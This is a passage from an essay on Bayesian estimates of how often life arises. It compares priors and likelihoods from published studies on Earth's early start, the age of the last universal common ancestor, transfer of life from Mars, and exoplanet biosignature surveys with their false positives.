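One success, described as "at least one", multiplies the prior by a factor proportional to p when p is near zero, which is why the agnostic with a log-uniform prior needed no cutoff. At rates near zero, the date multiplies the prior only by a constant. A prior with infinite weight on tiny rates still has infinite weight there after the update, so the date alone cannot set a lower limit that is independent of the cutoff.

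### A lottery with a uniform prior

Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life Is Common …?*, reached a more confident conclusion by comparing planets to gamblers who buy a lottery ticket every day. If a gambler picked from those who won within twelve days won within the first three, that suggests winning is not very hard.

They estimated that life took at most about 600 million years to begin once large impacts had stopped sterilising the Earth. (Brewer's restatement of their model uses 200 million years.) If q is the chance that life begins within such an interval, the chance that it begins within two of them is p = 1 − (1 − q)². They assumed that we could have found ourselves on any planet where life began within two intervals. The likelihood of finding that it began in the first is

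q/[1 − (1 − q)²] = 1/(2 − q)

This only doubles as q goes from 0 to 1. Even so, their result was that p exceeds 13% with 95% probability.

Almost all of that comes from their uniform prior on q. Before any evidence, this prior gives a lower limit of 0.05 on q and therefore 9.75% on p. The early date raises these limits to 0.068 and 13.2%. With a log-uniform prior on q cut off at 10⁻¹⁵, the same evidence would have raised the lower limit on q from 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

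Brewer, whose paper first appeared in 2008, traced the 13% to this prior. He used the likelihood for an exact date, with life beginning 0.25 billion years after the Earth became suitable and the window ending at the present, 4.3 billion years after it became suitable. The likelihood peaks at an expected waiting time of about 0.25 billion years, where it is only 6.3 times as high as in the nearly flat part beyond a few billion years. Brewer declined to give a lower limit, because his log-uniform prior puts infinite weight on long waits. If life is extraordinarily rare, he wrote, we would have to be "moderately lucky, but not obscenely so", which in his model means a chance of about one in seventeen.

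In a published *Comment* on the lottery paper, the physicist V. V. Flambaum objected that our existence might require life to have started early. If evolution from the simplest cells to humans needed about ten improbable steps, those steps would tend to be evenly spaced on the rare planets where all of them succeed in time. Ten steps in four billion years would be about 400 million years apart. Life would then appear early on every planet with observers, however improbable the first step was.

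Lineweaver and Davis, in *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis*, agreed that their inference would fail if our existence required life to start rapidly. They argued that it did not, because if life had begun later, we would have evolved later and measured an older Earth. This argument holds only if Earth would have stayed habitable long enough for us to evolve. On a common estimate, the brightening Sun will end plant life in about 0.9 billion years. If our evolution had taken the same amount of time, life on Earth could not have begun much more than 0.9 billion years later than it did and still produced us.

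### Three priors and a deadline

David Spiegel and Edwin Turner's 2012 paper, *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, builds this deadline into the likelihood. They assume that observers need some minimum time to evolve after life begins. The deadline is therefore that long before the present, or the time when conditions stopped favouring abiogenesis, if that came earlier. They use the "by t" likelihood, with the deadline in place of T, and start counting time half a billion years after the Earth formed. Times in the table are in billions of years.

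| Scenario | Life began within | Time available | Largest factor in favour of fast rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0.01 | 3.0 | 300 |
| Optimistic | 0.2 | 3.0 | 15 |
| Conservative | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

No geological evidence supports the hypothetical scenario. In the conservative one, life had only 0.9 billion years to start, either because evolution needs at least 3.1 billion years or because the young Earth's chemistry soon changed. A start within the first 0.8 billion years of that window is therefore unsurprising, whatever the rate at which life arises.

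For the optimistic scenario, they tried three priors on λ, with bounds at one origin per trillion years and one per million years. Integrating their formulas gives these probabilities that λ is below one per billion years.

| Prior on λ | Before the date | After the date |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Log-uniform | 50% | 9% |
| Inverse-square | 99.9% | 99.4% |

Their paper gives 12% instead of 9% for the log-uniform prior. Only the agnostic changes their mind much, and the result depends on the lower bound of the prior. If the bound drops to 10⁻¹¹ per billion years, a rate at which life would arise about once in the Galaxy, the 9% becomes 24%. At 10⁻²², or about once in the observable universe, it becomes 38%. As the bound drops, the 95% lower limit on λ falls from 0.1 to 3 × 10⁻⁹ and then to 10⁻¹⁹ per billion years.

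Spiegel and Turner also point out that λ probably differs between planets. Planets with a high λ would produce life earlier and observers more often, so an estimate based on our own planet would be too high for a typical one.

### Fast against slow

*An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) replaced the fixed minimum time for evolution with a second unknown rate, at which life turns into observers able to date rocks. Life and then observers must both arise within T = 5.304 billion years, the time from the first liquid water 4.404 billion years ago to the expected end of plant life. Kipping first tried log-uniform priors on both rates but rejected them because the results depended on the lower bound. He then compared two hypotheses, "fast" abiogenesis, where the typical wait is much shorter than t, and "slow" abiogenesis, where it is much longer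 than T.

Suppose that evolution to observers is slow, and that the evidence shows life began within a time t of the start. The date life began is then uncertain by t, and so is the time evolution took, because a later origin of life means a shorter evolution.

1. If abiogenesis is fast, life began almost at once, and the time evolution took is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T. The probability that it lies in the observed range is t/T.
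2. If abiogenesis is slow, every pair of durations that adds up to less than T is equally likely. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle of area T²/2, and the evidence picks out a square of area t². The probability is 2t²/T².
3. The odds of fast against slow are the ratio of the two, T/(2t).

The formula applies when t is below about 0.9 billion years, so that the square fits inside the triangle. Later dates need a longer formula. The 2 in the denominator comes from the second slow step. A planet that must also leave time for slow evolution is more likely to have had an early start, which makes our own early start half as surprising. If evolution is faster, the odds in favour of fast abiogenesis go up, so T/(2t) is a minimum.

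The table shows these odds recomputed for four pieces of evidence, along with the probability of "fast" for someone who starts with even odds and for someone who starts with odds of 1 to 100.

| Evidence | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds | From even odds | From 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microfossils, Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 | 74% | 3% |
| Stromatolites, Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 | 79% | 4% |
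| Carbon isotopes in zircon | 4.1 | 8.7 | 90% | 8% |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 | 93% | 12% |

Stromatolites are layered structures built by microbes. The last row comes from Kipping (2025), *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*. The word "strong" in the title follows a convention for odds above 10 to 1. With even prior odds, crossing that threshold raises the probability of rapid abiogenesis from 90% to 93%.

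The likelihood is flat at both extremes of λ, so the comparison needs no prior for how λ is distributed among the slow rates or among the fast ones. It still needs prior odds between the two groups, which Kipping takes as even, and it ignores the rates in between. Jaynes's beakers are a reason to expect one extreme or the other, but not a reason to think the two equally probable.

With a log-uniform prior, the conclusion still depends on where the range starts. If λT can be anything from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10³, the prior has fifteen powers of ten on the slow side and three on the fast side, so it favors "slow" by 5 to 1. Evidence that favors "fast" by 13 to 1 then leaves "fast" ahead by 2.6 to 1. If the range starts at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, "slow" leads by about the same margin. The 2025 result therefore measures how far the evidence should shift someone's odds, and it applies to planets whose conditions match the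 early Earth's, which Kipping says may be rare.

Kipping checked whether other assumptions could bring the odds below 10. Changing the date at which the biosphere ends lowers them to 11.3 at worst. Assuming that an unknown civilisation arose on Earth 350 million years ago lowers them to 10.4, and moving that date back to 535 million years ago lowers them to 10.0. These calculations all allow life to begin at any time while the planet is habitable. If life could begin only in the first 0.9 billion years, as in one of Spiegel and Turner's conservative scenarios, the same geometric argument gives odds of about 4 instead of 13.

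### How old is the common ancestor?

The last universal common ancestor, or LUCA, is the organism or population from which all known life descends. Life must be older than LUCA, so a date for LUCA gives a date by which abiogenesis had happened. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimated LUCA's date from genes that had duplicated before LUCA. Because LUCA passed on both copies, it appears twice in each gene's family tree, and a fossil that dates a split between lineages in one copy's half of the tree also dates the same split in the other copy's half.

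The last universal common ancestor (LUCA) is estimated to have lived 4.2 billion years ago, with a 95% interval of 4.09 to 4.33 billion. None of the evidence used to calibrate the molecular clock falls near that date. The analysis limits LUCA's age to between 2.95 billion years, based on chemical traces of oxygen-producing photosynthesis, and 4.51 billion years, based on the impact that formed the Moon. Within that range, the estimate depends on the rate at which proteins change.

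Kipping's odds fall below 10 if LUCA is younger than about 4.14 billion years, which is inside the interval, and they are 8.4 at 4.09 billion. Moody and colleagues also give a wider range that combines their analyses, 3.94 to 4.52 billion, and at its younger end the odds are 5.7. The start of the window matters as much, because t is the small difference between two large ages. With LUCA at 4.2 billion years, the odds would be 8.9 if the Earth had become suitable for life a hundred million years earlier, soon after the Moon formed, and 25 if it had become suitable a hundred million years later.

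Goldman and Becerra (2024), in *A New View of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, praised the study but called the dating of any ancient ancestor complex and uncertain. They found the result surprising because it leaves only 100 to 200 million years for chemistry to produce an organism that already had about 2,600 proteins, by the study's estimate.

Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) raise a more specific objection in *Reduced Amino Acid Substitution Matrices Find Traces of Ancient Coding Alphabets*. Living cells build proteins from twenty standard amino acids, but the earliest probably used fewer. Standard molecular clocks assume there were always twenty, so they add time to account for the burst of changes that came when a new one joined. This made family trees 21% too old on simulated data. When Douglas and colleagues applied a standard clock, without capping the age, to the enzymes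 that attach amino acids during protein building, the estimated age was about three billion years greater than the Earth's.

Two of the five gene pairs behind the LUCA date are enzymes of this kind, but Moody and colleagues got compatible dates when they repeated their analysis with each gene left out in turn. The correction that Douglas and colleagues tested is also small so far. In the cases where it helped, it moved the root of the tree by at most about 4% towards the age of the Earth. Their work gives a reason to suspect that 4.2 billion years is too old, but it doesn't provide a better figure.

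Molecular clocks and geological evidence also give different dates for later events. According to Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, some clocks date the origin of oxygen-producing photosynthesis to between 3.5 and 3.2 billion years ago, whereas most of the geological evidence points to between 3.2 and 2.8 billion. *Abiotic sources of fixed nitrogen sustained early ecosystems* (2026) treats LUCA's age as open, and its own clock analysis starts by making every date from 4.4 to 3.5 billion years ago equally likely. At the younger end of that range, Kipping's odds are about 3 to 1. Kipping accepts that his result depends on a recently published date that may not hold up.

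### Existence, the present time and the date

The published likelihoods for λ look incompatible, since Brewer ended the window at the present and Kipping at the end of the planet's habitability. Brewer and colleagues show that each uses a different part of the same evidence. They apply full indexical conditioning, their rule for observers who reason from their own existence, to N planets that each have a window T. If life here began at t and the present is t_now, the likelihood is proportional to the product of three factors:

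- existence of any observers: 1 − e^(−NλT)
- the present time: (1 − e^(−λt_now)) / (1 − e^(−λT))
- the date of abiogenesis: λe^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λt_now))

Brewer's 2008 likelihood is the factor for the date of the event. Multiplying it by the factor for the present time cancels the terms in t_now and gives λe^(−λt)/(1 − e^(−λT)), a simplified form of Kipping's likelihood. The table uses a million planets, with T = 10, t_now = 4.5 and t = 0.5, all in billions of years.

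| Rate λ per billion years | Existence | Present time | Date | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.063 |
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Between λ = 10⁻³ and λ = 2, the present time contributes a factor of 2.2 and the date a factor of 3.3, which together give the 7.4 found earlier. At slow rates, life would more often begin after the present, so its having begun on Earth before now slightly favours fast rates. Only the existence factor goes to zero as λ goes to zero.

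The derivation assumes that every inhabited planet has the same number of observers, regardless of when its life began. If an early start leaves time for more observers, a randomly selected observer is more likely to live on a planet with early life, so the date is weaker evidence.

With the existence factor, the date also gives a real lower limit. For the same million planets, with a log-uniform prior on λ that has no lower cutoff and an upper bound of 1000 per billion years, existence alone gives a lower limit of 1.7 on the expected number of inhabited planets. Adding the fact that life on Earth had begun by 0.5 billion years raises the limit to about 1,000, because the date shifts weight from slow rates to fast ones. With an upper bound of 10 per billion years, the limit rises only from 1.3 to 10, because the prior includes fewer fast rates. Anyone who follows Carter in dropping the existence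 factor has no lower limit in either case until they choose a lower cutoff for λ.

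## What a second success or a run of failures would add

The date of life's origin does little to rule out tiny rates, because it describes the same success we already knew about. Another planet would be a new trial. Suppose astronomers choose ten suitable planets by size and orbit, examine them all, and find life on exactly one. Suppose also, for now, that the survey makes no mistakes and that life there began separately from ours.

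### One inhabited world among ten

Let the Galaxy have N = 10⁷ suitable planets. Earth contributes the at-least-one likelihood and the survey contributes the exactly-one likelihood for ten trials:

L = [1 − (1 − p)^N] × 10p(1 − p)⁹

The first factor is almost flat above p = 10⁻⁶, while the second keeps rising until p = 0.1. The existence of life on Earth therefore favours p = 0.1 over p = 10⁻⁶ by less than one part in ten thousand, but the survey favours it by 39,000 to 1.

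With the log-uniform prior, the 1/p in the prior cancels the p in the likelihood, so the posterior density above 10⁻⁶ is proportional to (1 − p)⁹. The posterior probability below p is then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives a lower limit of 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or 0.0051.

With the inverse-square prior, one p remains in the denominator:

posterior density ∝ [1 − (1 − p)^N] (1 − p)⁹ / p

This is the agnostic's posterior after a single success, multiplied by (1 − p)⁹. Its total weight is 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/(N + 9) = 16.70 − 2.83 = 13.87, and 5% of that is 0.693. The weight below a small p is again Np − (Np)²/4 + (Np)³/18 − …, which reaches 0.693 at Np = 0.84, so the lower limit on p is 8.4 × 10⁻⁸.

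| Prior | Earth alone | Survey alone | Earth and survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Log-uniform | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻³ | 5.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Inverse-square, cutoff 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The agnostic's limit rises by a factor of about 48,000, and none of that increase comes from Earth. The nine empty planets lower the optimist's limit slightly.

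The pessimist needs both successes. Either one alone leaves the limit within a factor of five of the cutoff. Together they raise it by more than seven powers of ten, and moving the cutoff from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³⁰ no longer changes it. Near zero, each independent success multiplies the prior by one more power of p, so two successes remove the need for a cutoff whenever the exponent a is below 3. (Someone with a = 3 would now be where the pessimist was before the survey, with a limit of 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.)

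The "survey alone" column applies if, as Carter argues, life on Earth has a constant likelihood. The dispute over whether our own existence counts as evidence would then no longer affect the agnostic's lower limit, but it would still change the pessimist's by seven powers of ten.

### Life on Mars

The extra power of p requires that the second planet would have been lifeless without its own abiogenesis. Mars may not meet this condition. Meteorites from Mars show that rocks travel from there to Earth, and Turyshev (2026), in *Natural Lithopanspermia to Earth*, works out what microbes inside them would have to survive. Most of these rocks spend 100,000 to 10 million years in space, so microbes would need half a metre to a metre of rock to shield them from radiation. A rare few arrive within 100 to 10,000 years, and microbes in those would need only a few centimetres or decimetres. Turyshev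 treats an origin on Earth as the default and early Mars as the only serious outside source.

The quickest trips may be much shorter. Davis, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Could life have been transferred from Mars to Earth?*, simulated 100,000 fragments for each of four ways of leaving Mars, and the first arrivals came within a decade. Only about one to four fragments in each 100,000 would have hit the real Earth in ten million years. They also exposed bacterial spores, under a thin film of dead bacteria, to ultraviolet light for 16 days. Spores lasted longer when the light came in long cycles, as it would on a slowly turning rock. The exposure was far shorter than any of the simulated journeys, so their conclusion that transfer is plausible under favourable conditions rests more on the orbital simulations than on the spore experiment.

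*How bio-friendly is the universe* concludes from this traffic that traces of life on Mars would very probably belong to a branch of Earth life. It describes Jupiter's moon Europa as a better place to look for a second origin, because contamination falls off sharply with distance.

We can put a number on the damage. Let t be the probability that life, once it existed on one of the two planets, would have spread to the other. Given life on Earth, the likelihood of finding it on Mars is

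t + (1 − t)p

As p goes to zero, this levels off at t, and the extra power of p disappears. With the log-uniform prior and N = 10⁷, finding life on Mars would give a lower limit of 0.05 if t were zero and 0.037 if t were 0.1%. If t were 1%, the limit would drop to 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, and at 10% it would be 1.9 × 10⁻⁷, hardly higher than the limit from Earth alone. Few people would be confident that t is below 0.1%. Martian life could still be strong evidence if biologists showed that its chemistry was too different from ours for the two to share an ancestor.

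Life found around another star would be much more likely than life found elsewhere in the solar system to have begun independently of ours. The Sun can capture a rock from another system only if it arrives at no more than about 4 kilometres per second, and any microbes aboard must survive a far longer exposure to radiation than on a trip between neighbouring planets. Turyshev finds that such transfers cannot compete as an explanation of life on Earth. If life does spread between stars, inhabited planets should cluster, and *Statistical Signatures of Panspermia in Exoplanet Surveys* (2015) proposes testing for this once surveys have found enough of them.

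### Empty worlds

If a survey finds nothing on n planets, the likelihood is (1 − p)^n. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit on p is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/n, the same as the surgeons' rule.

NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory is meant to examine about 25 rocky planets. Arney, Parenteau and colleagues (2026), in *Habitable Worlds Observatory (HWO): Living Worlds Working Group*, write that finding no signs of life on 25 planets would put the frequency of observable biospheres below 10% at 95% confidence. Their formula gives an upper limit of 11% for 25 planets, and a limit of 10% requires 28 or 29 planets. They also allow for planets too young to have life. If a tenth of the planets were twins of Earth seen at random moments in its history, about 11% of the twins would not yet have life, and the survey would need 33 planets to have a 95% chance of finding a twin with life.

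To combine the evidence from the empty planets with the evidence from life on Earth, we multiply (1 − p)^n by the at-least-one likelihood. The table gives the 5% and 95% points of the posterior for ten million suitable planets, before and after a survey finds 25 of them empty.

| Prior | 5% point before | 5% point after | 95% point before | 95% point after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 0.0020 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
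| Log-uniform | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.43 | 0.017 |
| Inverse-square, cutoff 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The failures remove probability from the upper end of the posterior. They reduce the lower limit under the optimistic prior by a factor of 25 but barely change the other two. The pessimistic prior already made an empty survey likely, so the result has little effect on it. Even under the agnostic prior, the new upper limit of 0.017 still allows 170,000 inhabited planets.

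In *Testing Origin-of-Life Theories with the Habitable Worlds Observatory*, Ranjan, Schlecker and colleagues (2025) write that ruling out life on 20 to 50 planets would give "prior-independent evidence" that abiogenesis is intrinsically unlikely. This is fair if "unlikely" means below about one in ten. If p, the chance of life on each planet, is one in ten, the chance of finding 25 empty planets is 7%. It rises to 97.5% if p is one in a thousand and to almost 100% if p is one in ten billion. The survey could not tell the last two apart, and theories of a rare origin disagree about values like these. Ranjan and colleagues want at least 50 planets for a different test, of whether life is more common on planets that received more ultraviolet light when they were young.

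Angerhausen and colleagues use a stricter level, 99.9%, at which it takes about 40 empty planets to bring the upper limit on the fraction with life below 0.2, and about 80 to bring it below 0.1. They apply this level to two planned missions, using the prior from Jeffreys' rule. LIFE, a proposed European-led infrared telescope, would characterise about 6 planets in its basic version and 16 in a larger one, so finding nothing would give upper limits of 57% and 28%. The Habitable Worlds Observatory could check about 17 planets for oxygen and about 20 for water, and finding nothing would give upper limits of 26% and 23%. At the 95% level with a uniform prior, the four limits are 35%, 16%, 15% and 13%.

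They also ask what happens if some of the planets that look empty have life. In their model, 20% doubt about each observation means that 20% of the apparent failures count as hidden successes, so the estimated fraction can never fall below 0.2, however many planets the survey covers. They describe this as the most pessimistic reading. I think it is too pessimistic to be useful as a general rule, because a telescope can miss life only on planets that have it.

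If a search misses half of all inhabited planets, the likelihood of n failures is (1 − p/2)^n, and the upper limit on p only doubles, to about 6/n. Searching more planets would still lower the limit.

### Limits and measurements

Chen and Kipping's *On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* compares three kinds of evidence to determine which could measure the rate of abiogenesis, λ, and which could only bound it: an earlier date for the first life on Earth, laboratory attempts to create life that all fail, and a survey of Earth-like planets. The paper uses a log-uniform prior on λ.

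An earlier date for life on Earth and failed experiments give only lower limits on λ. An earlier date favours faster rates but sets no upper limit. Failed experiments lower the highest rate worth considering, but Chen and Kipping treat that rate as a sharp upper end to the prior, so below it the only evidence is still the date of life on Earth.

A survey can constrain λ from both sides. If 30% of surveyed planets five billion years old had life, the posterior would peak near 0.07 origins per billion years and narrow as the survey grew. If all of them had life, or none did, the posterior would concentrate at one end of the prior and again give only a one-sided limit.

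By their measure, how much we learn from a survey depends on the slowest allowed rate for the origin of life, a cutoff nobody knows how to set. If the cutoff is one origin per trillion years, the early start of life on Earth already leads us to expect life on most similar planets, so we would learn very little from finding it on all of them. If the cutoff is one origin per galaxy or per observable universe, the expected fraction drops and we would learn much more from the same discovery.

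Chen and Kipping leave Mars and other Solar System bodies out of their survey because life could have travelled between them. They note that evidence of a second, separate origin on Earth would be very informative. When the expected number of origins per planet is small, the chance of a second origin given a first is about half that number, so a second origin on Earth would also supply another power of p.

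### One detection within 100 light-years

Balbi and Grimaldi (2020), in *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, ask what a single detection near the Sun would imply for the whole Galaxy. They assume the Galaxy has 10¹⁰ potentially habitable planets and consider a survey out to 100 light-years, a region that contains about 3,500 of them (3.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the total). They treat the expected number of planets in the Galaxy with detectable signs of life as unknown, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁸.

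With a log-uniform prior and a complete survey, one detection puts that number above 10⁵ with more than 95% probability. The lower limit, calculated as for the ten planets, is 0.051 divided by the fraction of the Galaxy searched, or about 150,000. If the survey had covered only a few of the 3,500 planets, the limit would be higher, because success in a smaller search implies a higher rate. Finding nothing would change little, only making values above about a million less likely.

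Balbi and Grimaldi leave Earth out of the calculation, which matters for their pessimist's inverse-square prior. With that prior, the detection alone gives a lower limit of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, close to the cutoff at 10⁻⁵. Multiplying by the at-least-one likelihood for Earth raises the limit to about 0.9. They also report that a detection would favour the optimist's prior over the pessimist's by a Bayes factor above 10⁸. Most of that factor comes from the cutoff, since the probability of a detection is only about one in ten billion under a pessimistic prior that extends down to 10⁻⁵.

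The conclusion weakens if life spreads between stars. Balbi and Grimaldi model this by assuming that inhabited planets are up to 100 times more common around an inhabited planet than elsewhere. Our neighbourhood would then be richer in life than the Galaxy as a whole, and the effect is strongest if life spreads over about a thousand light-years. Turyshev's results make it unlikely that rocks carrying microbes spread life this way.

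The first inhabited planet found may be of an unusual kind. *The First Remotely Detected Biosignature May Not Be the Most Common* (Kopparapu 2026) compares a rocky planet like Earth with K2-18b, which is 2.6 times as wide and probably has a deep hydrogen atmosphere. When a planet like K2-18b passes in front of its star, its atmosphere gives a signal about 32 times stronger, so the James Webb Space Telescope could detect it 32 times further away, in a volume 32³ times larger. Inhabited planets of this kind could be 30,000 times rarer than inhabited Earths and still be equally likely to supply the first detection. The bias should be weaker for the Habitable Worlds Observatory, whose range depends more on how far a planet appears from its star.

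Each success adds a power of p only if the trials share the same p. If planets like K2-18b have their own per-trial probability, life on one of them is a first success for that class and does not add a second power of p for planets like Earth. The two successes strengthen each other as evidence only to the extent that both probabilities depend on the same unknown.

### When a detection may be false

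Gases that suggest life can also have other sources. Kipping, in his 2026 paper on life searches, asks what a survey can establish if nobody knows how often this happens. Let f be the fraction of planets with a signal from life, and c the fraction on which something else produces the same signal. A planet tests positive with probability

1 − (1 − f)(1 − c)

Swapping f and c changes nothing, so the number of positive results cannot show which of the two is responsible. With uniform priors on both, the Bayes factor in favour of life, after k positives among n planets, is

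1/(n − k + 1) + 1/(n − k + 2) + … + 1/(n + 1)

If all 25 planets in a survey tested positive, the Bayes factor for life would be only 3.9 under uniform priors. Reaching 10, Kipping's threshold for strong evidence, would require 12,366 planets, all positive. Two other priors that he considers equally neutral raise that number to 44 trillion and 67 trillion. Under the uniform priors, nine negative results with no positives would be strong evidence against life. One positive among ten planets gives a Bayes factor of 0.19, or about 5 to 1 against life.

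The enormous numbers come from allowing c to be almost 1, so that nearly every planet would give a false positive. If Kipping caps c at 0.9, 14 positive planets are enough. A cap of 0.99 requires 83, and 0.999 requires 461. He doubts that anyone could justify one cap over another, and the case of phosphine supports him. In 2020 chemists proposed the gas as a sign of life with no known false positives on rocky planets. After a report of phosphine on Venus, others found several ways to make it without life.

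For a survey with few positives, what matters is how small c is, not whether it might be close to 1. The table shows the earlier case of one positive among ten planets, with the log-uniform prior on p, N = 10⁷, and c treated as known.

| False-positive rate per planet | Lower limit on p |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10⁻³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻² | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

A false-positive rate of 1% removes nearly all of the survey's improvement on the limit of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ from Earth alone. The combined limit drops sharply once the rate exceeds about one in 2,600, because the likelihood no longer falls to zero as p does.

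Astronomers hope to reduce c by studying each planet more closely. Arney and colleagues list the known ways in which oxygen can build up without life and an observation that would exclude each. For example, a planet with more than about fifty times Earth's ocean water could accumulate oxygen, but detecting dry land would rule that out. Finding methane with the oxygen would count strongly against all the known alternatives. Such checks can make c small for the listed mechanisms, but they can't show how many mechanisms the list is missing, which makes a rate below one in a thousand hard to establish.

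Kipping's remedy is to split the survey into two groups in which false positives are equally common but life is not. A large difference in the number of positives would then have to come from life. With two groups of 12 planets and uniform priors, 40 of the 169 possible outcomes give strong evidence for life, and with 76 planets or more, at least half of the outcomes do. These fractions are not the probabilities of getting strong evidence. With 24 planets, strong evidence requires a difference of at least seven positives between the groups. If life were present on 10% of one group and 50% of the other, with false positives on 10% of both, the expected counts would be 2.3 and 6.6, a difference of about four.

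It is also hard to find a suitable split. Planets inside and outside the habitable zone would probably differ in their chemistry, and so in their false positives. Kipping tentatively suggests comparing planets that are alone in their star's habitable zone with planets that share it with a neighbour. If life can travel between neighbours on exchanged rocks, the same process that stops Mars from counting as an independent trial, it should be more common in the second group. Nothing obvious would make false positives more common there, so a higher rate of signals in that group would help to show that they come from life.
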